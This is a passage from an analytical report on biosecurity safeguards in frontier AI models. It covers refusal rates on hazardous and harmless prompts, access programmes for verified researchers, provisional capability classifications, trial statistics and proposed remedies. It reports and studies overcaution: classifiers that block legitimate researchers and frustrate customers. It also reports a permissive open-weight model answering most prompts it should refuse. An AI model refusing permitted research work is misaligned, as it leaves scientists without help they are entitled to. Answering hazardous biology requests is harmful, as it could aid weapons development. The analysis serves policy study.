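Strict safeguards don't have to block this much, either. In early October, xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most hazardous prompts and still answered nearly all the harmless ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of hazardous prompts in one 2026 run and 73.5% in a later one, apparently because Google had added a new filter, while its score on harmless prompts changed by at most about two points.

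The benefit of the refusals is less certain. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, answered 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that models should refuse. SecureBio argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are available, and estimates that those models are about four months behind. That may be too pessimistic, because BioTIER doesn't grade accuracy. Some of DeepSeek's answers may be useless to an attacker, and a model four months more advanced might give useful ones.

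### Access for verified researchers

Developers can avoid many of these refusals by verifying who the researchers are. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Selected institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets demanding conditions. An organisation must prove its identity, describe its research and use the models only for purposes OpenAI has approved. The form includes questions about the organisation's controls against insider threats, including who oversees access. The terms require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

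OpenAI also has a separate model for biologists, which *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced in April. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for it since September. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to trusted developers of biological defences. Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models. In August, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to Opus models while it set up an access programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

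*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, January 2026) proposes checks for specialised biological tools, with stricter checks for riskier tools.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may use it through the developer's service | Who may download the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | anyone | anyone |
| 2, low | anyone | identified users with a relevant affiliation |
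| 3, medium | identified users with a relevant affiliation | identified users who also have a reason to use it |
| 4, high | identified users who also have a reason to use it | identified users with a specific project that needs it |

A working email address and an institution with an interest in biology would be enough for the basic check. If access requires a reason, the user might also have to show a government identity document and some publications. If it requires a specific project, the user might have to show a grant. Online use requires less checking because the developer can watch for unusual patterns and keep its safeguards in place.

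The same general model answers both homework and virology questions, so it doesn't fit on one row of this table. BioTIER's tiers are a better guide because they sort requests instead of models. Under tiers like these, a model could answer the 149 dual-use prompts for a verified researcher and refuse them for everyone else.

Verification establishes who people are but not what they intend, and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone pursuing a weapon could ask many of the same questions. The people in Anthropic's five misuse cases were working scientists, so a check of publications and affiliation might not have stopped them. Verified access therefore suits thresholds about novices better than thresholds about experts, who are most likely to pass the checks. Verification also creates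 a new risk by giving people a reason to steal approved accounts.

Honest researchers can fail the checks, too. An independent researcher may have no organisation to apply through, and Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They report calls for more flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted a person to judge each case instead of an automated system. Human review would be fairer, but slower and more expensive.

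### How provisional classifications have ended

A provisional classification can end when evidence confirms it, when evidence supports a lower classification, or when a newer model replaces the classified model. Confirmation has been rare in biology, and the closest example is Anthropic's firmer wording about Mythos 5.1.

No developer appears to have moved a frontier model down in biology after classifying it as high capability. Google came closest when it cleared Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but it had only said the model might have reached its critical level. Marshall and colleagues describe the main developers' classifications in mid-2026 and mention no reductions. OpenAI, for example, had kept GPT-5.5 at High.

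Usually a newer model replaces the first and inherits its classification, so nobody determines whether the first model was highly capable in biology. Anthropic, for instance, judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, then expected Opus 4.8 to match or exceed Opus 4.7 in the relevant abilities.

### Why the decisive tests remain unfinished

Once the safeguards are running, a developer gains little by finding out whether it needed them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the safeguards cost 2 units a month, a trial takes 12 months, and the developer sells the model for 15 months. A result that cleared the model would save 6 units over the last three months. If the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of getting that result, the expected saving is 1.8 units, before subtracting the cost of the trial. If it replaces the model before the trial ends, it saves nothing. A result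 that confirmed the danger would leave the safeguards in place and attract bad publicity.

Frustrated customers put pressure on developers, who can satisfy them more quickly and cheaply by revising a classifier than by running a laboratory trial. Anthropic rewrote and retrained Fable's classifier in several weeks, whereas Active Site's trial took more than a year and cost $1.9 million.

Governments and other developers would gain more from the answer, because it would help them decide which models need protection. No single company can capture that benefit, so governments, or several companies together, have a good reason to pay for the trials.

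The safeguards can also interfere with outside testing. When Fable's classifier diverted a question in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 answered it and the tool recorded the switch in a separate log. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested.

### Why one null result is not enough

Even a finished trial that found no effect might not justify weaker safeguards. Active Site's trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model doubles those odds, and counts the model as high capability if it does. A model with no effect would produce a null result about 95% of the time. One null result would then lower the developer's estimate only from 20% to about 14%, which is still far above the 2.5% at which safeguards became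 worthwhile in the illustrative calculation.

A larger trial would need about 400 people in each group, five times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the same doubling. At the same cost per person, it would cost about $10 million. A null result would then lower the probability to 5%, still twice the threshold. A second null result from a trial of that size would lower it to about 1%, provided that the second trial didn't share the flaws of the first.

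When a developer removes safeguards, it should remove protection against theft of the model's weights last. It can quickly switch a classifier back on if new evidence is worrying, but it can't recover weights stolen while security was relaxed.

### Possible remedies

The remedies below all have precedents outside AI, but developers have adopted few of them for biology.

| Remedy | Precedent outside AI | Practice among AI developers |
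|---|---|---|
| Named test | EPA's negotiated orders of the early 1990s listed the information that could end a restriction | OpenAI says laboratory uplift studies might change its conclusion, but not what result would |
| Deadline | EPA must recheck certain exceptional pesticide limits after five years | Anthropic set no date for deciding about Claude Opus 4 |
| Outside reviewer | European authorities must agree before a laboratory uses weaker protection for modified microbes of doubtful class | SecureBio tests OpenAI's models but doesn't decide their classification |
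| Published reasons | A US court faulted EPA in 2008 for failing to explain data behind three decisions on the children's margin | Google cleared Deep Think without publishing its analysis |
| Safeguards adjusted one by one | NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules in stages | Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifiers |

Naming a test in advance would do the most to settle the question, because the developer could not change the standard after seeing the result. The developer would have to specify who takes part, the smallest effect that matters and how certain the answer must be. For example, it might promise to narrow its classifiers if two trials with science graduates both ruled out a doubling of the odds of success. It would also need a way to replace a test that newer models had made obsolete, and would have to fix the new test before anyone runs it.

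A deadline is useful only if the safeguards stay in place after it passes. If they lapsed automatically, a developer could remove them by not testing. A better rule would set a date by which the developer must publish its evidence and renew, change or end the classification. The date should apply to the whole line of models, or each release would reset the deadline.

An outside reviewer could catch a badly reasoned decision. MCNAIR notes that Anthropic gave third parties a nearly final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for some other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological risks. MCNAIR thinks one was warranted because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and was less confident in its conclusion. But a reviewer can't make up for a trial that nobody has run, and has little influence if the developer can ignore the advice.

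Publishing reasons is a small burden by comparison. A developer can keep hazardous tasks secret and still report how many people took part, how large the effect was and what limit it had set beforehand. If Google had done this for Deep Think, other developers would have an example of the evidence needed to clear a model.

The remedy developers already use is to adjust safeguards one by one, which doesn't require them to settle what the model can do. Anthropic could let Fable answer more health questions without deciding whether it had been too cautious about the model as a whole. But many small relaxations could remove most of the protection while the classification stayed the same. Between early October and early November 2026, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80%, while it answered only slightly more of the harmless ones. SecureBio noticed because it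 kept repeating the test. Developers that loosen a safeguard should publish their scores on both kinds of prompt from before and after the change.
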